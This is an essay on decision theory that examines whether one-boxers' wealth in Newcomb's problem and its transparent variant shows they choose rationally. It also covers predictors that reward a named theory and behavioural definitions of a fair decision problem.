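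Lewis did not think the defence could convert anyone. He asked whether one-boxers must at least admit that a predictor could reward irrationality, whatever rationality turns out to be, and regretfully concluded that they need not. A predictor might announce that she will leave a million for whichever act is irrational by EDT's standard. If that act is one-boxing, then one-boxing is excellent evidence of a million, so EDT recommends it after all. The same goes for two-boxing. A follower of EDT can therefore never be certain, as she chooses, that a million awaits only those who reject her theory's advice. Two-boxers can be certain of this about their own theory in Newcomb's problem, so Lewis called the dispute a standoff.

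The transparent problem is as close as possible to the case Lewis ruled out. There is no contradiction, because once a follower of EDT has looked, she learns nothing more about the money from her act. But before she looked, she could foresee that she would end up poor, and step 2 of the argument from riches requires only that.

### Two thousand people, sorted by what they saw

Suppose 2,000 people each play the transparent game once. If box B is full, 1,000 of them would one-box and the other 1,000 would two-box. If box B is empty, everyone takes both boxes. The predictor is right about exactly 99% of each group.

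| | 1,000 one-boxers | 1,000 two-boxers |
|---|---|---|
| Saw a full box | 990 people, $1,000,000 each | 10 people, $1,001,000 each |
| Saw an empty box | 10 people, $1,000 each | 990 people, $1,000 each |
| Average for the group | $990,010 | $11,000 |

Two-boxers did better by $1,000 among people who saw a full box, and everyone did equally well among people who saw an empty one. One-boxers did not do better in either group, yet their overall average is 90 times higher. This is an example of Simpson's paradox. It arises because 990 one-boxers saw a full box and only 10 two-boxers did. If 990 two-boxers had seen a full box, they would have averaged $991,000, which is $990 more than the one-boxers.

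A two-boxer reads the table row by row, since people in the same row had the same money in front of them, while a one-boxer reads the bottom line. Schwarz points out that both readings depend on first deciding who counts as facing the same choice, and he distinguishes ways of deciding this that favour different theories. Ahmed groups people by the information they had when they chose. Schwarz groups them by all the relevant facts outside their control, including what is in the box. Supporters of FDT seem to group together everyone who faces the problem, regardless of what they saw.

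| Who counts as facing the same choice | Richer in the original problem | Richer in the transparent problem |
|---|---|---|
| People with the same information | One-boxers | Two-boxers |
| People with the same money in front of them | Two-boxers | Two-boxers |
| Everyone who plays the game | One-boxers | One-boxers |

The three lines reproduce the verdicts of EDT, CDT and FDT, at least where box B is full or opaque. Ahmed complains that two-boxers can't justify holding the contents of an opaque box fixed without assuming what they are trying to prove. Schwarz agrees, but says that Ahmed and supporters of FDT can't justify their own groupings either. He concludes that the argument from riches always begs the question when people use it to choose between decision theories. Adam Bales reached a related view in *Richness and rationality* (2018), agreeing with Lewis and Terry Horgan that the argument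 leaves the debate over CDT unresolved.

### A game with equal opportunities

Wells is more hopeful, and thinks that wealth can be a sign of rationality if the people we compare had an equal opportunity to succeed. He means that differences in their wealth must not reflect systematic differences in their circumstances, where a circumstance is one of the causal hypotheses *K* in Lewis's version of CDT. Newcomb's problem does not meet this condition, because a full box is a better circumstance than an empty one, and one-boxers face a full box far more often than two-boxers do. So to compare CDT and EDT fairly, we need a game in which the theories recommend different choices but their followers face the same circumstances equally often.

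Frank Arntzenius had already tried to build one. As Schwarz tells it, the Yankees beat the Red Sox 90% of the time. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before you bet, a perfect predictor tells you whether your bet will win. If you learn that you will win, you would rather win $2 than $1, and if you learn that you will lose, you would rather lose $1 than $2. So a follower of EDT always backs the Red Sox, and loses 70 cents a game on average. A follower of CDT backs the Yankees and gains 70 cents. Wells finds this argument ingenious but subtly unsound, and offers a more elaborate game:

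1. A distributor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he puts a check for $6,000 in a box. If it lands tails, he puts in an invoice for $4,000. You will get whichever it is.
2. A predictor forecasts whether you will pay $3,000 for the box or take it for free.
3. She then sets a light. If the box holds the check and she expects you to take it for free, she turns the light on. If it holds the invoice and she expects you to pay, she turns the light off. Otherwise she tosses a coin to decide.
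4. You may look at the light for free, or pay $2,000 to avoid looking.
5. You either pay $3,000 for the box or take it for free.

Paying for the box is a pure waste of $3,000, whatever is inside. A follower of EDT nevertheless pays if she has seen the light. Here are her expected payoffs, leaving out the $2,000 fee and treating the predictor as perfectly reliable:

| What she knows | Pay $3,000 for the box | Take it for free |
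|---|---|---|
| She hasn't seen the light | −$2,000 | $1,000 |
| The light is on | $3,000 | $2,667 |
| The light is off | −$3,667 | −$4,000 |

In the middle row, if she pays, the predictor must have expected it, and with that forecast, the light can be on only if the box holds the check. If she takes the box for free, the predictor must have expected that, and the box has a one in three chance of holding the invoice. Paying is therefore better news by $333, and by the same amount if the light is off. Wells shows that she still prefers to pay if the predictor is only 99% reliable.

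Before she looks, the follower of EDT can see that this would happen and that it would cost her dearly. She pays $2,000 to avoid looking, then takes the box for free, and loses $1,000 on average. A follower of CDT looks at the light, takes the box for free whatever it shows, and gains $1,000 on average. A coin toss determined the contents before the predictor did anything, so each of them had the check in the box half the time. Wells directs the old taunt at followers of EDT, asking why they are poor when the game is fair.

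The game also shows that giving people equal opportunities differs from sorting them by what they saw. Among people who saw the light on, those who paid for the box would be richer on average than those who didn't, and the same is true among people who saw it off. Anyone who compared only people with the same information would therefore have to praise those who paid. In the transparent problem, sorting people by opportunity and sorting them by what they saw produce the same groups, because people see the money itself.

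An obvious objection is that a follower of EDT would do as well as anyone if she could commit herself in advance to looking and then taking the box for free. Perhaps she does worse because she can't commit herself, not because her choices are irrational. Wells answers that the follower of CDT can't commit herself either, so this can't explain why the follower of EDT does worse.

Ahmed replied in *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere* (2020), also in *Mind*. He denies that Wells has described any single decision problem in which followers of EDT do worse than followers of CDT with the same opportunities. He extracts four possible problems from the example and argues that followers of EDT do at least as well as followers of CDT in each, though they typically have better opportunities. He adds a case of his own in which he says followers of CDT do worse with equal opportunities.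 According to Weatherson, Ahmed's complaint is that the two players are not in equivalent situations at the first stage, because each knows which theory she will use later and so they have different evidence bearing on whether to look.

Weatherson answers that if this makes the comparison unfair, the argument from riches is unfair in Newcomb's problem too. A follower of CDT expects an empty box there, and a follower of EDT expects a full one, because each knows what she will do. This seems right, and it damages Ahmed's position, since he wants the argument to work in the original problem. It also isn't clear what an equivalent first stage would be. The players differ in what they expect to do later only because they follow different theories, and the game is supposed to compare those theories.

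Followers of CDT also have losses to explain. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) presents a single choice in which following CDT loses money in expectation. It then extends this to a sequence of choices that forms a Dutch book, a set of deals that together guarantee a loss.

### Wealth created and wealth received

Wells compares how much people have at the end, and so needs games in which they started in equal positions. In Gallow's dialogue, Chloe begins with the same idea. She proposes that an act is irrational if the alternative would have earned more in the circumstances that people who do that act usually face. This gives the two-boxer's answer in Newcomb's problem, but it fails in a game with a black door and a white door. The predictor puts $100 behind whichever door she expects you not to open, and she is right 80% of the time. Whichever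 door you choose, the other would have been better on average, so every choice comes out irrational. Chloe then tries comparing players as if nobody could predict them, but drops that too because she knows that the predictor can.

In the end she gives up on levelling the opportunities and changes what she measures. An act's credit is the amount by which it improves on the alternative, averaged over the circumstances in which people who choose it tend to find themselves:

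Value added by *a* = Σ P(*K* | *a*) × [U(*K* and *a*) − U(*K* and the alternative)]

When you have two options, choosing one is irrational if the other would have added more money or wasted less. Two-boxing adds $1,000 and one-boxing wastes $1,000, however reliable the predictor is. Both doors waste $60, so you may open either. On this view, wealth is a sign of rationality only when a person's decisions created it. Chloe compares the one-boxer to someone who inherits a fortune. We don't take his wealth as proof that he is a shrewd investor, because we want to know what his decisions contributed to it.

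Applying this to the 2,000 people in the transparent game reverses the ranking. Each two-boxer gets $1,000 more than they would have by taking one box, so together they create $1,000,000. Of the one-boxers, 990 forgo $1,000 each and 10 gain $1,000 each, for a net loss of $980,000.

Erica finds a case in which the proposal gives strange advice. One envelope holds $20 for certain. The other holds $100 if the predictor expects you to take the $20, and nothing otherwise. The predictor is right 90% of the time. People who take the risky envelope average $10, so they waste the extra $10 they could have had from the safe one. People who take the safe envelope get $20 but pass up an average of $90 in the other, so they waste $70. Chloe has to say that you should take the risky envelope, even though people who take it end up with half as much on average. She accepts this because the people who take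 the safe envelope had more money within reach and wasted more of it.

This probably won't persuade a one-boxer. Under the formula, an act gets credit for the difference it makes when everything outside the agent's causal control is held fixed, but one-boxers and two-boxers disagree about whether to hold those things fixed. Erica replies that she also deserves credit for the million, because leaving the $1,000 is evidence that the million is there. That reply works only if box B is opaque. If she can see the million, leaving the $1,000 is no longer evidence of anything she wants, and she would have to agree with Chloe, as she did about Fred.

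### A theory that wins by luck

Weatherson thinks that for almost any two theories, someone can find a game in which one makes its followers richer than the other does. He illustrates this with a game that compares EDT with the theory in Gallow's dialogue. You see a coin toss and publicly choose Up or Down. An opponent who has reliably predicted your whole strategy, but hasn't seen the coin, then guesses how it landed. After heads, Up pays 40 if she guesses correctly and 400 if she doesn't, while Down pays nothing, so everybody chooses Up. After tails, Up pays 28 if she guesses correctly and 40 if she doesn't, while Down pays 44 if she guesses correctly and nothing if she doesn't.

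If your strategy is to choose Down after tails, your choice reveals how the coin landed. You get 40 after heads and 44 after tails, an average of 42. If you always choose Up, your opponent learns nothing from your choice and has to guess at random, so you average 220 after heads and 34 after tails, or 127 overall. A follower of EDT who sees tails compares 44 with 34 and chooses Down. Someone who maximises value added chooses Up, because it beats the alternative by 12, whereas Down would beat it by only 4. On average, she ends up about three times as rich as the follower of EDT. Different beliefs about what they would have done after heads can't explain this, since both players know that they would have chosen Up.

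Weatherson does not count this as a point for Gallow's theory. If the prize of 400 were cut to anything below 60, the follower of EDT would be the richer one. Yet that prize is available only after heads, when both players choose Up regardless, and neither considers it after tails, when they disagree. So which player ends up richer depends on the size of a prize that is irrelevant to their disagreement. He concludes that supporters of EDT can't coherently use the argument from riches, and he suspects the same is true of anyone whose theory evaluates choices only by what can still happen.

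He leaves open whether people who reject that restriction can use the argument, and names Soares and Benjamin Levinstein as defenders of such a view. His game suggests that they might be able to. A follower of UDT who sees tails does consider the prize after heads, because she compares whole policies. She chooses Up if the prize is above 60 and Down if it is below, so it isn't luck that she gets the higher average in each version of the game.

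### What the sorting takes out

This gives one-boxers in the transparent problem a reply that followers of EDT can't make. All the comparisons that favour two-boxers hold fixed what was in box B. But under the predictor's rule, the contents of box B depend on what the person would do on seeing it full. If we compare only people who saw the same thing, we remove the one way in which their policies could have made them rich or poor, so the only difference we find is the $1,000.

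Suppose a drug prevents strokes by lowering blood pressure and has a mild side effect. If researchers compared treated and untreated patients who had the same blood pressure after treatment, they would find no benefit and a small harm. They should sort patients by blood pressure before treatment, because sorting by it afterwards removes the drug's benefit from the comparison. Similarly, whether to sort the 2,000 people by what they saw depends on whether the contents of box B come before or after the thing we are testing. The contents come after the policy that the predictor forecast but before the act of taking one box or two.

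The rejoinder also distinguishes Newcomb's problem from the eye-colour game. Suppose Blue and Green had always had each other's habits. Blue would now be making $1,001,000 a month and Green would usually be making nothing, so the million would still have gone to the person with blue eyes. In Newcomb's problem, if a one-boxer and a two-boxer had always had each other's policies, the million would have gone to the other person. This assumes that the forecast tracks the policy itself. If the predictor relied on some neural quirk that merely tends to accompany one-boxing, the million would still go to the person with the quirk, and Wells would have the stronger argument.

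Two-boxers can accept all of this and still take the $1,000, because they treat which policy to adopt before the prediction and which boxes to take afterwards as separate questions. For Schwarz, rationality is about making the best of the situation you are in. One-boxers reply that you can't keep to a policy of leaving the $1,000 and also take it. Someone who resolves to leave it, but picks it up when she sees the million, was a two-boxer all along, and 99 times in 100 the predictor would have left her box empty.

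## Rewards tied to a named theory

Two-boxers can also challenge the argument from riches with a different problem. Suppose a predictor reads your mind to find out which decision theory you follow, and pays you $1,000,000 if it is the one she named in advance. Neither what you do nor what you would do affects the payment. She can name any theory, so for every decision theory there is a problem in which its followers get rich and everyone else gets nothing.

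*Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?*, a 2026 online post in defence of FDT, sets two such problems side by side:

| | The predictor pays only followers of CDT | The predictor pays only followers of FDT |
|---|---|---|
| Follower of CDT | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Follower of FDT | $0 | $1,000,000 |

Each theory's followers get more money in the problem built for that theory. According to the post, the box with the $1,000 is no longer needed, but putting it back shows how little the players' choices matter. If both problems include the $1,000, followers of both theories will take it, since taking it doesn't affect whether they receive the $1,000,000. In each problem they act identically, yet one leaves with $1,001,000 and the other with $1,000.

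### The objection in four steps

The objection to the argument from riches then goes like this:

1. For any theory T, the followers of T end up richest in a problem where the predictor pays only them.
2. Their wealth in that problem does not show that T is rational.
3. Newcomb's problem resembles that problem in the relevant way.
4. So the wealth of one-boxers in Newcomb's problem does not show that one-boxing is rational.

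Step 1 is true by construction. For step 2, suppose that coming out richest in one problem were enough to show that a theory is correct. Then the left-hand column of the table would show that CDT is correct, and the right-hand column would show that FDT is. But they can't both be correct, because if you see a full box in the transparent problem, CDT recommends taking the $1,000 and FDT recommends leaving it. The predictor doesn't have to name a serious theory, either. A comment on the post proposes "Bad Decision Theory", whose followers do the opposite of whatever CDT recommends, and she could make them millionaires too.

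Steps 1 and 2 are enough to refute the argument that a decision theory is correct because its followers got rich in a single problem. They don't show that wealth is never evidence of rationality, and they don't support two-boxing.

Steps 1 and 2 also do not affect the version of the argument from riches that criticises people only for passing up a better option available to them. A follower of CDT in the right-hand column has no better option, because she gets nothing from the predictor whatever she does. Nor do these steps answer the separate complaint that a theory leads people to lose money when they could have walked away, since someone the predictor declines to pay has not lost any money.

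So the objection depends on step 3.

### Alphabetical decision theory

Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a deliberately silly theory called "alphabetical decision theory". Its follower always picks the option whose description comes first in the alphabet, so she drinks bleach when offered bleach or water. But she does very well if a reliable predictor rewards exactly the people who follow this rule and punishes everyone else. A follower of CDT can say that Newcomb's problem favours EDT and FDT in the same way, and that one-boxers' millions give us no more reason to accept their theories than her rewards give us to accept hers.

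Yudkowsky and Soares give three answers. One is that we already know the alphabetical rule gives bad advice in most other problems, so when its follower gets rich, we can safely attribute that to the predictor. They make a similar argument about EDT, citing its advice in the smoking lesion case.

This helps FDT only if FDT gives good advice elsewhere, which its critics deny. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), the philosopher William MacAskill argues that FDT can tell you to take a box that you know contains a live bomb to save $100. Schwarz says he knows of no case in which CDT, properly spelled out, gives bad advice, and suspects Ahmed would say the same about EDT. He also thinks Ahmed and Price have shown that medical cases like the lesion would have to be highly unusual to cause trouble for EDT. Everyone agrees that drinking the bleach is a mistake, but they disagree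 about the cases that separate the serious theories.

Yudkowsky and Soares also answer that saying Newcomb's problem rewards irrationality begs the question, because the two sides disagree about whether one-boxing is irrational. The claim that a problem rewards irrationality may explain why a theory we already know to be bad does well there, but it can't show that the theory is bad.

They are right about that, but a careful two-boxer doesn't need to call anyone irrational at this point. She can say that one-boxers' wealth is no evidence either way and rely on the dominance argument to show that two-boxing is correct. The four-step objection challenges only one piece of evidence, and its strength doesn't depend on whether one-boxing is rational.

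Their remaining answer, which addresses step 3, is that Newcomb's predictor responds to what you will choose, not to how you arrive at the choice. Yudkowsky had already made this point in *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality* (2008), where he imagined a different being who rewards people for picking an option because it comes last alphabetically, but gives nothing to anyone who picks the same option for another reason.

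In Newcomb's original game, a follower of the alphabetical rule chooses according to what her options are called. If they are called "one-box" and "two-box", she one-boxes, and the predictor fills box B. If they are called "take both boxes" and "take only box B", she takes both and finds box B empty. Newcomb's predictor treats her like anyone else who would make the same choice. A predictor who rewards the alphabetical rule, by contrast, pays her both times and pays nothing to a follower of FDT who one-boxes.

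Yudkowsky and Soares add that claiming agents have no say in which procedure they use is very different from claiming they have no say in what they do. This is less convincing. If someone applies her theory as a computer runs a program, her act follows from the theory and her situation, so it is hard to see how she has more say over the act than over the theory. In his earlier essay, Yudkowsky holds instead that we can choose whatever way of reasoning we like. But then a predictor who rewards one way of reasoning is rewarding something we control, so lack of control can't be what is wrong with the predictor's game.

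The answer to the objection doesn't depend on any claim about control. Newcomb's predictor treats people who would do the same thing alike, whereas a predictor who pays by theory treats them differently if they follow different theories.

### The follower of CDT who one-boxes

A two-boxer may reply that this distinction doesn't help her. Anyone who follows CDT consistently will take the $1,000, so a reliable predictor will leave the other box empty. She is no more likely to get the million than if the predictor had announced a policy of paying everybody except followers of CDT. A comment on *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* makes the same complaint, that Newcomb's predictor punishes "specifically agents who pick actions according to causal expected utility".

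We can test the reply on people whose actions don't match their decision theory. Suppose one follower of CDT is bad at arithmetic. She means to do what CDT recommends, but when she sees a full box she will get the sum wrong and leave the $1,000. Newcomb's predictor will put the million in box B if she foresees this mistake.

Someone offered to sell another follower of CDT a lock for box A before the predictor studied her. The lock would close if box B was full, so that she couldn't take the $1,000. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that a follower of CDT would eagerly bind herself like this, because doing so before the prediction makes the predictor much more likely to fill box B. In the transparent problem, the lock raises her expected payoff from $11,000 to $990,010, so she should be willing to pay up to $979,010 for it.

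The table shows what each predictor pays if she reads people correctly, leaving aside the $1,000 in box A:

| | Newcomb's predictor | A predictor who pays only followers of FDT |
|---|---|---|
| Follower of FDT who would leave the $1,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Follower of CDT who would take it | $0 | $0 |
| Follower of CDT who would leave it by mistake | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Follower of CDT with a lock on box A | $1,000,000 | $0 |
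| Follower of FDT who would take it by mistake | $0 | $1,000,000 |

The predictors agree about the people in the top two rows, and the two-boxer's reply considers only them. They disagree about everyone else.

The woman with the lock is the most important case. A two-boxer can say that the woman who is bad at arithmetic isn't a consistent follower of CDT, since she gets the million only by failing to follow it correctly. But the woman with the lock never makes a mistake by CDT's standard. She bought the lock because CDT recommended it, and at the boxes she has no choice left to get wrong. So a consistent follower of CDT can collect from Newcomb's predictor. The lock would not help her with a predictor who pays only followers of FDT. To get that money, she would have to give up CDT before the predictor read her mind.

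A CDT follower who expects someone to pay her $1,000,000 for following FDT has an excellent causal reason to convert, and would gladly do so if she could. An FDT follower who expects to meet a predictor who pays only CDT followers has an equally good reason to convert to CDT. So the fact that people would pay to stop following a theory doesn't show that the theory is wrong, though one-boxers sometimes make a great deal of the CDT follower's eagerness to bind herself. The important difference is that in Newcomb's problem she only needs to bind a single choice, rather than change her whole theory.

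A two-boxer can retreat to the narrower claim that someone who is free to choose when she reaches the boxes, and who then applies CDT correctly, can't expect to find a million. This is true, but it doesn't mean that the problem rewards theories by name. Whenever an act goes with a bad outcome, consistent followers of any theory that recommends the act will tend to do badly. Yudkowsky gives the example of people deciding whether to jump off a cliff. It would be odd to say that those who stay put have an unfair advantage over those whose principles require them to jump.

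She will reply that jumping causes the injury, whereas taking the $1,000 doesn't cause box B to be empty. That difference is real, but her argument now rests on the principle behind CDT, that only the effects of your act should count. It no longer relies on the predictor who pays people for following a named theory.

### Why the payments tell us nothing

Both sides can agree that wealth is no guide to rationality when the predictor pays by theory. They will explain it differently, though.

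A one-boxer can say that we learn nothing from the players' wealth there because each player would have got the same amount with any other policy. The follower of CDT in the right-hand column would have got nothing whatever she was disposed to do, as long as she still followed CDT. A two-boxer can say instead that we learn nothing from their wealth because, by the time the players acted, none of them could have got the million by acting differently.

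Both explanations fit the example of a predictor who pays by theory, but they give opposite results for Newcomb's problem. There, a two-boxer wouldn't get the million by acting differently at the boxes, but probably would have gotten it by following a different policy all along. Step 3 is true if the two-boxer's explanation is correct and false if the one-boxer's is, so the example doesn't show whether Step 3 is true.

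In the online dialogue *Why one-box?*, a two-boxer credits a decision only with the winning it causes, much as Gallow's Chloe does. The one-boxer complains that the two-boxer then has to call Newcomb's problem unfair to explain why she doesn't win.

Yudkowsky quotes a passage in which James Joyce defends two-boxing. Rachel takes the $1,000 and gets nothing else, while Irene refuses it and is rich. Rachel admits that she wishes she were the type to refuse, but says she is wishing for Irene's options, not endorsing her choice. Yudkowsky replies that a rational person might envy someone's genes, if somebody were paying for genes, but would never envy another person's mere choices. He concludes that if Rachel envies Irene's choice, she should just make it.

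If the predictor paid only followers of FDT, Rachel would clearly be right, because copying everything Irene did would get her nothing. In Newcomb's problem, whether copying Irene helps depends on what Rachel copies. If she had been going to refuse the money all along, she would probably be rich too. But if she is the type who takes it, and refuses today on an impulse nobody could have foreseen, she ends up $1,000 poorer. The advice to "just make it" is therefore good only for people who would predictably follow it.

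### Punishing the followers of FDT

The same construction works against FDT, and at least three of its critics have used it.

In 2018, Schwarz considered the suggestion that we judge decision theories as an engineer would, by asking which one to build into an agent so that it does best over its lifetime. He objected that FDT might not win even by this test. Someone might want to punish agents who use FDT and give them only bad and worse options, while giving great ones to agents who use CDT. An engineer who expected this would be wise not to build an agent that uses FDT.

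A reader replied in January 2019 that FDT can change your decisions but can't change which theory you started with. No decision theory can protect its followers from someone who punishes them for following it, so FDT's inability to do so is hardly a point against it. Schwarz answered that he doesn't think average success in a population is an adequate test anyway. He would rather ask which theory gives better results across a wide range of decision problems, however those problems came about. He thinks selfish followers of CDT generally do better by that test, though he admits he can't prove his test is the better one.

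The punisher would also be irrelevant to Schwarz's preferred test. That test measures how well people choose from the options in front of them, and the punisher gives followers of the two theories different options. So the example is a good reply to people who measure a theory by lifetime success, but it gives Schwarz no reason to think FDT is false.

Yudkowsky and Soares had written that it would be great news to hear that a beloved daughter follows FDT, since its followers get more of what they want. They suggested it would be strange if some other theory were correct. MacAskill answered that the theory he would want for her depends on what the world is like. If she might have a gene that causes cancer, he would hope she followed EDT. If she lived in a world where people burned followers of FDT at the stake, he would hope she followed anything else.

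This is a good answer to the argument about the daughter, because it shows that a theory can be correct without being good for you to hold. If a government burned everyone who believed that the earth goes round the sun, you would want your daughter to believe something else, but the earth would still go round the sun. For the same reason, the example of the stake is no evidence that FDT is mistaken. It shows only that Yudkowsky and Soares can't infer that FDT is true from the benefits of following it.

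Abram Demski, who had read a draft, replied that the claim is clearer for UDT, which gets the most utility as measured by the agent's original probabilities. He added that anyone who states a decision problem should have in mind some way agents would predictably come to face it.

On Demski's reading, the stake example doesn't count against UDT, because he is comparing policies and no policy can save someone whom the crowd burns for her theory. But this makes the claim much weaker, since it no longer implies that followers of the theory will be better off than other people. It is also close to a restatement of what UDT recommends, so a follower of CDT has little reason to be impressed by it.

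In June 2026, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog, in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, imagined a law under which the government tortures everyone who thinks FDT is right. His real-life example is that if you spend time around academic philosophers, they will think you are silly for adopting FDT, and this will make you sad. He grants that such examples may seem unfair, but says Newcomb's problem is "unfair in precisely this way", because it ties the money in the box to your judgements in a decision problem.

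The comparison with the law is very imprecise. Under the law, someone who believes in FDT but always acts as CDT recommends gets tortured, while someone who has never heard of FDT but always acts as it recommends goes free. Newcomb's predictor goes by what she expects you to do, whatever you believe. If she expects you to take only one box, she will give you the million even if you are convinced that taking both is rational.

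He has another example that is harder to dismiss. A predictor offers you a box that contains a million dollars if you would two-box in Newcomb's problem and nothing if you would one-box. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a similar mind reader and agree that she doesn't count against one-boxing. But she pays anyone who would two-box, whether they follow CDT or are confused followers of FDT. So one-boxers can't set this case aside just by pointing out that Newcomb's predictor responds only to choices. They also need to explain why it matters that the choice this predictor rewards belongs to a different problem.

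*Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* is partly a reply to Bentham's Bulldog. It points out that every problem that pays people for following CDT can be changed to pay them for following FDT instead, so neither side gains by citing such problems. This reply works for imaginary laws, but less well for mockery by philosophers, who may really make fun of FDT more than CDT. That would give you a practical reason not to mention FDT at conferences, but it has no bearing on which boxes you should take.

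### No theory comes out ahead everywhere

Yudkowsky and Soares grant that a predictor can punish people for using any particular procedure, that "no decision theory is safe" from this, and that no theory can outperform all others in all settings. For any theory, we can imagine a predictor who pays only the followers of a rival theory. They add that when someone punishes people for using CDT, we can't judge from the losses of CDT's followers which theory is better for making decisions.

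A theory can also lose to a foolish rule when nobody checks which theory an agent follows. The online post *ldt and everything else can be irrational*, whose title refers to the family of theories that includes FDT, gives an example about dividing money. Two players must agree on how to split $10, and one of them is a rock with "$9" painted on it, which counts as a demand for $9. A sensible procedure, X, works out that the demand is fixed and settles for $1.

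By symmetry, a player who uses X can average at most $5 against another player who uses X, but the rock gets $9. The rock therefore does better against X than X itself does, even though X responds only to what its opponent will do. One commenter objected that two rocks playing each other would get nothing. This is true, and it shows again that which player does better depends on the problem we choose for the comparison.

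After the concession, one-boxers can't argue that FDT is correct simply because its followers end up richer, since in some problems they don't. Yudkowsky and Soares instead claim only that FDT does at least as well as its rivals in every fair problem they have been able to construct. For that claim to support one-boxing, their definition of "fair" must include Newcomb's problem and exclude the predictor who pays people according to the theory they follow, and it can't depend on which theory earns more.

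## Fairness defined by behaviour

One-boxers who limit their claim to fair problems need a test of fairness that people can apply without first agreeing about who chose well. All the tests they have proposed define fairness by behaviour. A problem is fair if nothing about a player affects her payoff except what she does or would do. But the tests differ over which behaviour counts, and the transparent problem is fair under some of them and unfair under others.

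### From decisions to policies

In his 2010 work on timeless decision theory, Yudkowsky first defined a problem as fair if reliably and foreseeably doing worse in it than other people reflects badly on your rationality. This definition can't settle whether Newcomb's problem is fair, because two-boxers deny that their losses reflect badly on them. So he looked for a feature of the problem itself and settled on being "decision-determined", which roughly means that everyone who makes the same decision gets the same payoff, whatever reasoning led them to it.

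Past results can't show that the outcomes in a problem depend only on the choice made. Yudkowsky imagines two vaccines, A and B. Everyone who has chosen A was ill for a week. B makes people with one genotype ill for a month and people with a second genotype ill for a day. By coincidence, the few people who have chosen B all had the first genotype, so the length of the illness seems to depend only on the vaccine. Yet anyone who knows she has the second genotype would be foolish to choose A.

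He therefore applied the condition to the rules that generate the payoffs. These rules may not refer at any step to anything about the agent except what sort of choice she makes in a decision she definitely faces at some point in the problem. The rules may involve chance, so a predictor who fills the box for only 90% of one-boxers still satisfies the condition, provided nothing about the one-boxers determines which of them miss out.

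Newcomb's problem is decision-determined because its rules refer only to the agent's choice, both when the predictor fills the box and when the agent collects. Yudkowsky contrasted it with "action-determined" problems, whose rules refer only to acts the agent has already performed. He argued that no agent can do better in those problems than one who follows CDT. Newcomb's problem isn't action-determined because the predictor responds to a choice the agent hasn't yet made.

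Nozick's own version isn't decision-determined either. His predictor leaves the box empty for anyone she expects to choose at random, so someone who takes one box because of a coin toss does worse than someone who takes one box after thinking about it.

The wiki entry *Fair problem class* (Yudkowsky 2017) allows payoffs to depend on agents' "choices and policies" but not directly on their algorithm. In the FDT paper, from later that year, Yudkowsky and Soares call a problem fair if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her behaviour "in the dilemma at hand". They offer this definition informally and admit that nobody has yet formalised a satisfactory notion of fairness. The version that Schwarz refereed for a journal refers to "actual and counterfactual" behaviour, so it explicitly includes what the agent would have done in other circumstances, which the other wording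 leaves open.

The requirement of accurate beliefs excludes games in which the player is misled. A comment on *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* gives an example. Someone tells you that option A pays $10 and option B pays nothing, when the reverse is true. Followers of CDT, EDT and FDT all choose A and get nothing, while the contrarian follower of "Bad Decision Theory" chooses B and gets $10. The payoffs depend only on what people choose, but they aren't evidence of who chooses well.

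The words "in the dilemma at hand" exclude the predictor who pays $1,000,000 to people who would two-box in Newcomb's problem and then offers them a separate $1,000, because she responds to behaviour in a different problem. *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* argues that this predictor does not disadvantage FDT if the player understands the whole set-up. Suppose the player knows that any Newcomb's problem she meets is only this predictor's test. Two-boxing in the test and then taking the separate $1,000 gets her $1,001,000, while one-boxing in the test gets her at most $1,000, so a follower of FDT will two-box in the test.

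One commenter objected that a test the subject can recognise is a poor guide to what she would do in the real problem. This seems right. If she can't recognise it, her best answer depends on how likely she is to be facing the test, so Newcomb's problem no longer has an answer independent of that probability. One-boxers are better off excluding the case.

### The same-policy test

We can put the condition formally. Let O be the set of things an agent might observe in a problem. Her policy π assigns an act to each member of O or, if she may randomise, a probability to each act. Before she observes anything, the problem gives her a probability distribution over payoffs. Write D(*x*) for the distribution that agent *x* faces. The problem is fair if, for any two agents *x* and *y*:

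if π(*x*) = π(*y*), then D(*x*) = D(*y*)

In a fair problem, an agent's expected payoff depends only on her policy π, so we can write it as u(π). In the transparent problem, u is $990,010 for the policy of one-boxing only when box B is full, and $11,000 for the policy of always two-boxing. Nozick's own version is fair in this sense if policies can include randomising, since tossing a coin to decide is then a different policy from one-boxing outright.

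The narrower condition is that payoffs depend only on acts the agent has *already* performed. It has to mention the order of events because the original Newcomb's problem would otherwise pass. In that problem, everyone who one-boxes has the same 99% chance of a million, and everyone who two-boxes has the same 1% chance, so people who act alike have the same prospects. The problem fails the condition because the payoffs depend on a prediction made before the agent acts.

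Yudkowsky's condition of 2010 falls between these two:

| | Only acts already performed? | Only choices she is sure to face? | Only her policy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying a coat at a fixed price | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Newcomb's problem | No | Yes | Yes |
| Transparent problem (Drescher's rule) | No | No | Yes |
| Counterfactual mugging | No | No | Yes |
| Predictor who pays only followers of the alphabetical rule | No | No | No |

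Anyone who hands over $80 gets the coat, but real purchases are often less simple. Suppose a market trader quotes a lower price to customers he expects to walk away. He is responding to what they would do, much as the predictor does, so his stall passes only the test in the last column. If he instead quotes the lower price to customers with shabby shoes, two people with the same policy can pay different prices, and the stall fails every test.

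The alphabetical case is unfair because the predictor may pay only one of two people whose policies match.

Counterfactual mugging, which Vladimir Nesov described in 2009, requires the broadest idea of behaviour, because one of its payoffs depends on what you would have done in a situation that didn't arise. A predictor who is always right tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, she asks you for $100. If it lands heads, she gives you $10,000, but only if she predicted that you would pay on tails. The coin has landed tails, and she explains all this and asks for the $100. Followers of CDT and EDT refuse, because paying gets them nothing. A follower of UDT pays, because before the toss a policy of paying had an expected value of ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950, and a policy of refusing had an expected value of zero.

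When the coin lands heads, nobody makes a choice. Some people receive $10,000 and others receive nothing, only because of what they would have done on tails. The problem still passes the same-policy test, since everyone with a policy of paying faces the same gamble.

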